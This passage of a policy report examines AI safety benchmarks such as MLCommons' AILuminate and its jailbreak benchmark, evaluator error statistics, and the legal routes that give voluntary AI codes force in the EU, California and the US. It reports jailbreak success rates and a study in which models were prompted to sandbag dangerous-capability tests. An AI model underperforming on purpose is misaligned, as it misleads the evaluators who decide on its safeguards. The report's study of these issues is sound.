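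The full version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026), came out in October 2026, more than six months later than planned. It tested eight open-weight models with 264 prompts from 11 of the hazard categories, in their original and altered forms. It left out the specialised advice category because someone who attacks a chatbot's safeguards will ignore a disclaimer anyway. The share of safe responses fell from 88.92% with the original prompts to 81.35% with the altered ones.

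This smaller gap doesn't show that models have become safer since 2025, because the models, prompts, attacks and evaluator all changed. The rate of unsafe responses without attacks, about 11%, isn't typical of ordinary use either, because Maple and colleagues selected prompts that had already produced unsafe responses from at least two of 12 systems.

Among the hazard categories, violent crime had the lowest rate of unsafe responses without attacks, at 1.56%, but the largest increase under attack, to 16.67%. A model that reliably refuses a plain request may therefore still be easy to manipulate.

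Three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the attacks and refused, they may have failed to understand the altered prompts, or the evaluator may have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right, and only the first would count as a working safeguard.

The gap also has to be read together with the original rate. A model that goes from 40% unsafe responses to 45% has a gap of 5 points, so it counts as more "resilient" than a model that goes from 1% to 11%, a gap of 10 points, even though it is far less safe.

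The jailbreak benchmark uses the same grade cut-offs as AILuminate, but accessible systems can now have up to 31 billion parameters. The new limit changes which systems can serve as the reference, and so can change every system's grade.

### Languages, agents and uptake

MLCommons added French in February 2025 and announced it at the Paris AI summit, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reports. In May, MLCommons (2025) announced a trial of Chinese tests and a partnership with Nasscom, India's technology trade association, to develop Hindi ones. MLCommons lists Chinese among the available languages but also describes it as in development, so its status is unclear. Because translating prompts would not be enough for Hindi, MLCommons also asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related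 crimes, with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists.

Work on AI agents is at an earlier stage. MLCommons announced a reliability standard for them in June 2025 and describes a workstream that is developing design principles and demonstrations. Agents need their own test because their actions, such as deleting files, can cause harm even if everything they write is harmless.

By 2026, MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models, and others had started to use the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, cites AILuminate as evidence that several frontier models do well in normal use but are less safe under attack. The OECD lists the benchmark as *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The listing makes the benchmark easier to find but doesn't show that anyone relies on it.

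MLCommons has modest links to standards bodies. It joined other experts in advising the drafters of ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard, on how to disclose test results responsibly. It also presents its jailbreak results as useful evidence for companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. That standard sets out procedures but doesn't specify what to measure, so a benchmark could fill that gap. But MLCommons' view that the two fit together doesn't mean that the standards body requires the test.

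MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme in February 2026, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The organisation plans to offer testing as a service and a simple risk label that purchasing departments can use. The announcement only describes plans, and two of the backers sell AI models that could carry the label. A contract that requires a certain grade, or a buyer that rejected a model because of its grade, would be better evidence of uptake.

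### Secrecy and openness

A public test soon stops working because developers can train on it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored 26 benchmarks on how well their design guards against misleading users. AILuminate had the highest average, at 74 out of 100. The difference was greatest for longevity, or how well a benchmark stays reliable over time. AILuminate scored 75 and a benchmark with a private test set scored 52, while none of the others scored above 28. Some of the people who devised the scoring had also worked on AILuminate, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the explanation for the difference is convincing. Academics usually publish their test data so that others can repeat their work, which also lets developers train on it.

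People expect a legal rule to let a company find out what the law requires, see the evidence against it and challenge a mistake. AILuminate's assessment standard is public, so it meets the first expectation. Hidden questions aren't a serious problem either, as long as they test only what the standard covers, since students accept exams on the same terms.

The secret evaluator is harder to defend, because in practice its ratings determine what the public standard means. Suppose a law banned systems with a grade of Poor, and the reference was 0.5%. The ban would then apply from 180 unsafe responses out of 12,000. A company whose system had exactly 180 would want to see them, since a single response wrongly flagged as unsafe could be the reason for the ban. MLCommons would have to either reveal official prompts or leave the company unable to defend itself.

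For the jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues publish the criteria, the stages of marking and the evaluator's error rates. They withhold the attacks, which could help criminals, and the evaluator's configuration, and they keep the full records for authorised auditors and researchers. So far, a member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed how the attacks were implemented. A regulator would probably want a reviewer from outside the consortium.

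They also withheld each model's results for individual hazards because they couldn't yet give a proper margin of error. This is fair to developers, but it means a buyer can't find out whether a particular model is easy to manipulate on, say, self-harm.

Test questions can also leak during testing. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator normally has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

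Google DeepMind (2026) and several partners tried a technical solution in August 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties first approved the test code. Encrypted prompts and the model's weights then went into a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could inspect. AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased AILuminate prompts, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the responses. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

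This arrangement hides the test questions from the developer and the model weights from the evaluator, which removes a serious obstacle to testing closed models. It doesn't help a company that disputes its grade, because everyone still has to trust the organisation that marks the responses.

A public authority could hold the secret test instead. In the United States, NIST already runs a similar voluntary programme, which tests models on hidden data in a sealed environment, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first tasks cover image analysis in fields such as genomics, not safety, but the programme shows that a government agency can run tests on hidden data.

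A regulator that used AILuminate could let companies contest their grades without showing them the prompts in advance. It could keep the current prompts hidden, publish old ones after retiring them, and let a company with a bad grade ask independent people to mark the disputed responses again under a duty of confidentiality. MLCommons would have to keep paying for new prompts, and the human markers would sometimes disagree.

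## Judging whether a benchmark can support a legal rule

The EU's AI Act already allows benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models have systemic risk and whether a high-risk system is accurate and robust (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reviews about 100 publications on the flaws of benchmarks and concludes that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models. Eriksson and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the views in the paper are their own.

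A regulator can start with six checks:

1. Coverage. Do the questions deal with the risks that the law names?
2. Validity. Does the score reflect the behaviour that the law is about?
3. Resistance to training. Can a developer improve the score without making the model safer?
4. Measurement error. How far could the score be from the true rate of failure?
5. A justified cut-off. Why does the duty begin at this level and not another?
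6. Repeatability. Would an independent laboratory get the same result?

The EU Code already requires some of this. Its appendix on model evaluations requires them to have internal validity (accuracy within the test setting), external validity (results that hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the EU), cites this appendix.

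### Coverage of the risks in the law

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured how well popular benchmarks match the EU Code. It covered five benchmarks, chosen from those that five large developers report using in their public documents, and one newer test. The six have 194,955 questions in total, about 59% of them from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects.

A language model labelled each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tests, using 22 categories from the Code. To check the labels, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

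On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned reliability. A question could count in several categories, so these shares overlap. Only 31 questions concerned offensive hacking and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

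The six benchmarks were mostly tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so these zeros don't show that nobody tests for such dangers. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test that their review had found in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. They acknowledge that companies also use specialised outside evaluations, but object that these are often confidential and so don't make the companies publicly accountable.

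The human check is also weak evidence about the rare categories, because a sample of 597 questions would probably include none of the 31 on hacking and so couldn't show how well the model recognises them. The figure for hallucination is on the high side too, since it includes 88,648 MMLU questions, most of which test hallucination only in the sense that a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. The study does establish that reporting scores on these six benchmarks can't show that a company has assessed the risk of losing control of a model.

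More specialised tests exist, but they vary in maturity. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, describes testing for cyberattacks as quite mature and testing for manipulation and loss of control as an early-stage field. In one manipulation test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to transfer money. This is very different from the risk the Code addresses, which is manipulation that harms people on a large scale.

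Regulators also need to know which risks a benchmark leaves out, and most benchmark developers don't tell them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34% specified the risks they didn't cover. 81% tested only for known risks, typically with fixed prompts, so a model with an unforeseen danger could get a perfect score on any of these.

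### Whether the score measures safety

Eriksson and colleagues describe an image model that accurately identified X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs. Researchers found that it was recognising chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so its score did not measure how well it could detect a collapsed lung. When they removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20%.

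Safety is harder to define than a physical condition such as a collapsed lung. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. A law that required a certain harmlessness score would in effect adopt the definition used by the test's writers.

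A safety score can also reflect how capable a model is. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 open models with up to 4 billion parameters on five benchmark suites, in 741,312 runs. One suite tested for bias with multiple-choice questions. On the other four, automated judges rated each answer as harmful (scored 0), ambiguous (0.5) or safe (1). In a subset of 16 models, the main judge labelled 55% of answers to HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, as ambiguous, compared with 6% for Simple Safety Tests, which has short and obviously unsafe requests.

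Ambiguous labels were more common when the text was of poor quality. A model that responds to a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish can therefore get half a point for safety. Two invented models show what this does to a ranking:

| | Safe | Ambiguous | Harmful | Score if ambiguous counts as half | Score if it counts as harmful | Score if it counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
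| Model A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 65 | 40 | 90 |
| Model B | 60% | 5% | 35% | 62.5 | 60 | 65 |

Model A wins under the usual scoring but loses clearly if ambiguous answers count as harmful. In the actual study, a model's rank varied by an average of about seven places on HarmBench, but less than one on Simple Safety Tests, depending on how the researchers treated ambiguous answers.

Shaik and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks alone are insufficient evidence about the safety of small models. They didn't have people review the ambiguous answers, so nobody knows how many were dangerous. The problem is probably less serious for frontier models, because larger models received far fewer ambiguous labels in published results for one of the suites.

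Context matters for larger models too. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of safety benchmarks use single, isolated exchanges. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested what happens when the context changes. In September 2026 they published results for 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four risks that the EU Code always treats as systemic. Each model got the items in three forms:

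- the original wording
- altered versions, for example in a more casual style or with a follow-up asking the model to reconsider
- an invented work situation with background documents, a conversation history and some pressure to complete the task.

The altered versions changed no model's average by more than 3.5 points on a scale where 100 is safest. The work situations had much larger effects, lowering DeepSeek V4 Pro's average from 72 to 52 and raising GPT-5.6 Sol's from 80 to 88. A score from isolated prompts is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves as an assistant at work. The work situations are also an imperfect guide, because another language model invented them.

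Emmerson and colleagues also calculated a worst-case score, using each item's lowest result across the altered versions and work situations. These scores were 14 to 37 points below the averages. Part of the drop is inevitable because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. The differences between models are therefore more informative. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both averaged 72, but their worst-case scores were 36 and 50. The worst case is the better measure if the law is meant to protect against attackers, who can try a request in several ways and need only one to work.

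Altering a question can change what it tests. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, the figure was only 67%, so some low scores for that risk may be for a different request from the one intended.

### Training on the test and underperforming on purpose

Developers can train a model on a public test, deliberately or by accident. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that a coding competition website had published before 5 September 2021, but none of the later ones. This suggests that the model had memorised the answers. They also cite a study of 30 models in which developers had reported overlap between training and test data for only nine.

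AILuminate hides its official prompts to keep models from being trained on them. Emmerson and colleagues had to use public prompts, so they excluded results for the original wording from the final score. Rewording the prompts hardly changed the averages, which is some evidence that the models hadn't just memorised exact sentences. It doesn't rule out training on very similar requests.

A developer may also want a model to do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities if a high score brings extra duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues describe, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities while doing as well as before on harmless ones.

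Hidden questions don't prevent sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Evaluators also need time and access to bring out a model's best performance, for example by trying different prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that without this work, evaluators may seriously misjudge what a model can do. A regulator should therefore work out whether a company would prefer a high or low score before choosing safeguards for the test.

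### Errors by the evaluator

A small error rate in marking can produce a large error in the result when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose that 0.5% of a system's answers are truly unsafe. The evaluator misses 10% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. The measured rate is then:

measured rate = (0.90 × 0.005) + (0.01 × 0.995) = 0.01445, or about 1.4%

If the legal limit is 1%, this system fails even though its true rate of unsafe answers is half that. On a test with 12,000 prompts, it would give 60 unsafe answers, and the evaluator would catch 54 of them. But the evaluator would also flag about 119 of the 11,940 safe answers, so more than two-thirds of the flagged answers would be false alarms.

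There is a standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives from the same relationship:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Here it gives (0.01445 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.005, the correct 0.5%. But the regulator has to know how often the evaluator makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating this from answers that people have labelled, and shows how to calculate a margin of error for the corrected rate.

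That margin can be wide. Suppose people identify 1,000 safe answers and the evaluator wrongly flags 10 of them. Its false alarm rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 1.8%. Even if the 10% miss rate is exactly right, the corrected rate could be between zero and about 1.1%, so the regulator can't tell whether the system meets the limit. With 10,000 labelled safe answers and 100 false alarms, the range would narrow to roughly 0.3% to 0.7%, and the system would pass. An automated test may therefore need a lot of human labelling before it can support a fine.

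The correction becomes unstable when the evaluator is weak, and the margin of error can grow sharply, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If the evaluator misses every defect, no formula can recover them from the measured rate of zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a case, in which an AI judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

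Evaluators can also disagree. Shaik and colleagues found that two AI judges gave opposite verdicts, one "safe" and the other "harmful", on 11% of answers to Simple Safety Tests. With that much disagreement, the choice of judge could easily decide whether a system meets a 1% limit. Yet Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

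### What zero failures can prove

Suppose a system gives no unsafe answers at all. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly ask which p would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is still about 1%. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. These figures assume that every answer is marked correctly. If the evaluator misses 10% of unsafe answers, showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,300 prompts with no recorded failures.

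The prompts must also be independent. A test designer could reach 3,000 by writing ten versions of each of 300 prompts. If a model usually responds the same way to all ten versions, the evidence is closer to that from 300 prompts, and the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.1%.

Even if the prompts are independent, the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. It no longer holds if real users write in another language or have much longer conversations, or if attackers adapt their requests until one works. NIST has published a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy beyond the questions in a benchmark, and applied it to 22 models. The method helps when those questions are representative of a wider set, but no statistical method can correct for types of users missing from the sample.

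Finally, a low failure rate can still mean many failures. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would give 10,000 unsafe answers a day at a rate of 0.1%.

### A reason for the cut-off

Whether a 0.1% failure rate is acceptable depends on how bad the failures are, and few benchmarks take this into account. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A cut-off based on a simple failure rate would treat every failure as equally serious, as AILuminate's overall grade does.

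The cut-off should also depend on how many people use a system. Yu and colleagues built an illustrative test of how models respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude each gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times greater for ChatGPT's model, largely because the researchers assumed that 59% of these teenagers used ChatGPT and only 3% used Claude. These estimates are rough, but they show why a regulator might set a stricter limit for a widely used system than for a rarely used one with the same score.

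Combining several measurements in one score requires another judgement. Emmerson and colleagues let users of their dashboard choose how much a model's capability should count against it:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight given to capability. Suppose model A has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 70, while model B has a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20. If w is 0, model A leads 80 to 60. If w is 0.5, model B leads 69 to 49. Neither weight is a measurement error, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks capability is in itself. A regulator that uses such a score should therefore choose the weight openly and defend it.

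Yu and colleagues suggest borrowing safety margins from engineering, where designers allow for conditions worse than those they tested. Suppose a regulator wants no more than 1% unsafe answers in real use and believes real users could get them five times as often as the test indicates. It would set the test limit at 0.2%. A system could meet that limit by giving no unsafe answers on 1,500 prompts. The regulator would also need evidence for the factor of five, such as a comparison of earlier test results with the rates of unsafe answers after release.

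A cut-off also has to keep its meaning over time. AILuminate's relative grades would cause trouble here, because another company's release can move them.

### Repeating the test

A company that disputes a result should be able to have someone else repeat the test, but this is often impossible. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language model benchmarks in which only four came with scripts for replicating the results. No more than ten of the benchmarks' developers had run the evaluation several times or reported statistical significance.

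A repeatable test requires a record of the exact model version, the date, the settings, the prompts and the evaluator version. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code, data and results so that others can repeat the whole process. But a company can change a model that runs on its own servers, so an outsider who repeats the test a month later may be testing a different version. A regulator could require the company to keep the tested version available until the appeal period ends.

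Automated judges can also leave gaps in a benchmark's results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two judges that Emmerson and colleagues used, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses. A laboratory that relied on this judge alone would have had no scores for those responses, possibly the most dangerous ones.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on draft guidance by March 2026.

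### Three legal uses of a score

How good a benchmark has to be depends on what the law does with the score.

| Use | What the score decides | Quality needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Which models get a closer look | Cheap, misses few dangerous models, hard to underperform on; some false alarms are acceptable |
| One item in a body of evidence | Nothing alone; officials weigh it with other evidence | Known scope, stated margin of error, repeatable |
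| Pass or fail | Whether a company has met a legal duty | All six checks, and a way to contest the result |

A false alarm in screening leads a company to do some extra testing, but nobody looks further when screening misses a danger. Vanschoren proposes two tiers of tests. All general-purpose models would first take relatively cheap tests of capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models above a threshold or meant for high-risk uses would then take more demanding tests for particular dangers. He wants the benchmarks reviewed every six months and the threshold set by a group of experts from several disciplines.

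Even a screening test has to justify the burden it places on the provider. *Science Policy Forum Paper*, the AI security company Irregular's summary of an article in *Science*, describes a three-step check of whether a required evaluation is proportionate to that burden. The evaluation must first give meaningful information about the risk. Six general-knowledge benchmarks would fail this step for loss of control, however little they cost to run.

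If the Commission uses the same kind of benchmark score to classify a model as having systemic risk under the AI Act, the provider immediately takes on additional legal duties. The provider should therefore be able to respond with other evidence, which wouldn't be necessary if the score only led to another test.

For the second use, Prandi and colleagues recommend a "portfolio of evidence" that also includes red-teaming and monitoring of models in use. A benchmark in such a portfolio can be narrow, as long as everyone knows what it covers, but the other evidence should have different weaknesses. Five benchmarks that use the same AI judge may all miss the same unsafe answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

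Officials must also understand the score's limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent. The sample was small and the answers were self-reported, but a busy official might not do much better.

A pass-or-fail rule demands the most of a benchmark because nothing else can compensate for a bad test. The rule also has to specify who must prove their case when the result is uncertain. Suppose a system gives 108 unsafe answers to 12,000 prompts, a rate of 0.9%, and the limit is 1%. Even with perfect marking, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.1% because of chance. The company therefore fails if it has to prove that it meets the limit, but passes if the regulator has to prove a breach. Lawmakers should decide who has the burden of proof, not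 the people who run the test.

None of the benchmarks discussed here meets all six requirements for a pass-or-fail rule on systemic risk. Some could support a narrower rule, such as one requiring a chatbot to refuse a defined set of obviously unsafe requests, with people checking every failure. Passing would show only that the chatbot refuses those requests, and the law should describe a pass that way.

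### Using imperfect benchmarks now

Regulators have good reasons not to wait for better tests. Companies are already releasing models, and without benchmarks a regulator has to rely more on training compute or the companies' own judgement, both of which have serious flaws. Vanschoren argues that benchmarks can reveal dangerous tendencies in models that aren't among the most capable. He also notes that many models gave unsafe responses to more than 10% of AILuminate's prompts.

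Measurement error is a much smaller problem at such high rates. With the evaluator from the first calculation, a measured rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 10.1%. The evaluator can therefore identify a bad system quite reliably, even though it can't establish whether a good one is below 1%. Legal demand might also lead companies and governments to pay for better tests, which otherwise bring little commercial reward.

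The main objection is that an official test can make people less careful. Yu and colleagues warn that strong results can create a "false sense of security". Once a score has legal consequences, companies will also work to improve it, and it may become a less reliable measure of safety. A company with limited staff might neglect an unmeasured danger, such as a model's ability to evade oversight, to improve its results on a danger covered by the legal test. Companies that have built their procedures around a test may also resist replacing it.

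The objection is strongest against rules that reward a good score. A regulator can avoid much of the problem if a bad score can lead to an investigation or further tests, but a good score does not excuse a company from any other duty to look for risks. Companies would still have some incentive to train for the test, but they would gain much less from it than if a good score were enough to permit a release.

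The law can also make a benchmark easier to replace. It could describe the danger that a test must measure and let a public authority choose the test, with an expiry date for each approval. The authority would then have to justify keeping an old test, and companies would know from the start that their investment in passing it might not last.

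## Giving a voluntary text legal effect

A voluntary text changes a company's legal position only when someone with authority attaches a consequence to it. Governments and lawmakers have tried at least six ways to do this for AI. These methods differ most in who would notice a broken promise and what consequences would follow.

| Route | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows a breach | How it changes | Main weakness |
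|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting (G7 Hiroshima code) | A developer chooses to report | Anyone who reads the published answers | Criticism | The G7 revises the code | A developer can simply not report |
| Political commitment with deadlines (White House) | A company signs | The company's own auditor and board | Official displeasure | New talks between officials and companies | Nobody can enforce it |
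| Duty to follow one's own framework (California) | The developer's revenue and its models' training compute | The state attorney general | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | The company rewrites its framework | The vaguest promise is the easiest to keep |
| Code accepted as a way to show compliance (EU Code) | A provider signs | The AI Office | The company loses its simplest proof of compliance and may face a fine under the AI Act | The AI Office encourages revisions | A breach of the code isn't automatically a breach of the law |
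| Harmonised standard (AI Act) | A provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed | The provider or an accredited body, then public authorities | The company loses the presumption of compliance | Standards bodies revise the text | Slow to arrive |
| Safe harbour (Texas) | A company accused of a violation points to a framework it followed | The attorney general and the courts | The company loses its defence | NIST publishes a new version | The framework is too general to show clearly who failed it |

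### Public reports on the Hiroshima code

The G7's Hiroshima process produced 11 principles for developers of advanced AI and a code of conduct that explains how to carry them out. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), describes how organisations report on their adoption of the code. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor adoption, which led to a voluntary questionnaire. Organisations answer questions about their own practices, and anyone can read the answers online.

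The code is soft law, meaning it is not legally binding. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) points out that nothing guarantees a company will follow such texts. The wording also gives organisations a lot of discretion. Under one principle, they should monitor for misuse "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk", and they judge what is appropriate.

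A published answer is still useful. If a developer writes that outsiders test its models before release, a customer can ask for the test reports, and a regulator who later gains the power to demand documents can compare them with the dated statement. The bigger problem is that a company with poor practices can stay silent, and readers can't distinguish it from one that never got round to answering.

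Reporting can also make later legislation easier. Habuka and Socol de la Osa found the code largely compatible with the G7 countries' rules, so a government could make the questionnaire compulsory without creating many new duties. They also want the G7 to add ways for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. At present, someone who discovers that a company's report was wrong can only complain publicly.

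### The White House commitment

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls on their models' capabilities and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend), outside assessments, and an independent board committee to review progress. The commitment isn't fully multi-stakeholder, since no academics or civil society groups signed it, but a government could get companies to sign a multi-stakeholder text in the same way.

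The original text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.

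By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Dates make a promise much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But a company meets the deadline just by hiring an auditor, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can decide how low to set them. The controls have a clear enough goal, since they are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, but there is no shared test of whether they succeed.

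The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It can ask companies about their progress but has no announced way to punish them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. The omission matters because the commission enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which could cover a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep.

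The route does have two advantages. The companies and officials went from a general promise to dated tasks in only about two months. It also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU Code. Companies that want government contracts or friendly policy have reason to keep a president satisfied, although this pressure lasts only while the president cares about the subject.

### California's duty to follow a published framework

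California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, turns a company's own promises into legal duties. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, summarises it as a requirement to disclose safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also comply with the framework they publish. If they don't, the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

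These heavier duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A small developer with a powerful model is therefore exempt, a gap that the California Report on Frontier AI Policy had warned about.

The act lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves the content to the company. These topics include thresholds for catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, and how the company takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. Multi-stakeholder texts can therefore gain legal effect in California through a company's framework. A developer that copies a measure from the EU Code into its California framework must follow it in California too, even though the state's lawmakers never voted on that measure.

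A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Revisions keep the text up to date, but they can make the company's duties lighter as well as heavier. The act also gives lawyers a reason to write cautiously, because a promise that outsiders "will" test every model is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" outside testing.

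The attorney general also needs evidence, and most of it is inside the company. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two further laws that could help, both signed on 9 September. One sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. The other creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. As Xinhua describes them, the laws regulate auditors but don't oblige developers to hire them, although the title of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are now mandatory.

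That may change. Mills reports that on 18 September Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which he expects to include outside evaluators, independent verification of frameworks and reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model. OpenAI had supported the two audit laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had opposed them because California would get its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. That objection is reasonable, since an auditor who qualifies in California might not count as independent under the EU Code.

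Private plaintiffs can't claim the act's penalties, but they have started to cite it in court. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs cite the act to argue that a developer can't use its model's autonomy as a defence.

### The EU Code as proof of compliance

The duties behind the EU Code come from the AI Act and apply whether or not a provider signs the Code. The Code became an accepted way to show compliance only after the European Commission and the member states' AI Board approved it.

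The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed one chapter, and Meta signed none. The large Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance by "alternative adequate means". It could, for example, write its own account of how it evaluates models and why this satisfies Article 55. It would be free to choose its methods, but it couldn't know in advance whether the AI Office would accept them. The Commission's main argument for signing is that signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork.

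A less noticed benefit of signing is the taskforce that signatories have set up, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Much of the Code depends on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", so the taskforce can change a company's duties by agreeing on what those words mean, without changing the text. People who worried about private workshops during the drafting have the same reason to want to read the taskforce's conclusions.

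Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaks its duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when setting the fine. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which could cost far more than a fine.

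Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that supervision was very cooperative until 24 August, when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the Office now expects providers to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The Office can use such requests to check whether a company has done its paperwork, but it will learn of a skipped safety test only if it asks about the test and the company answers honestly.

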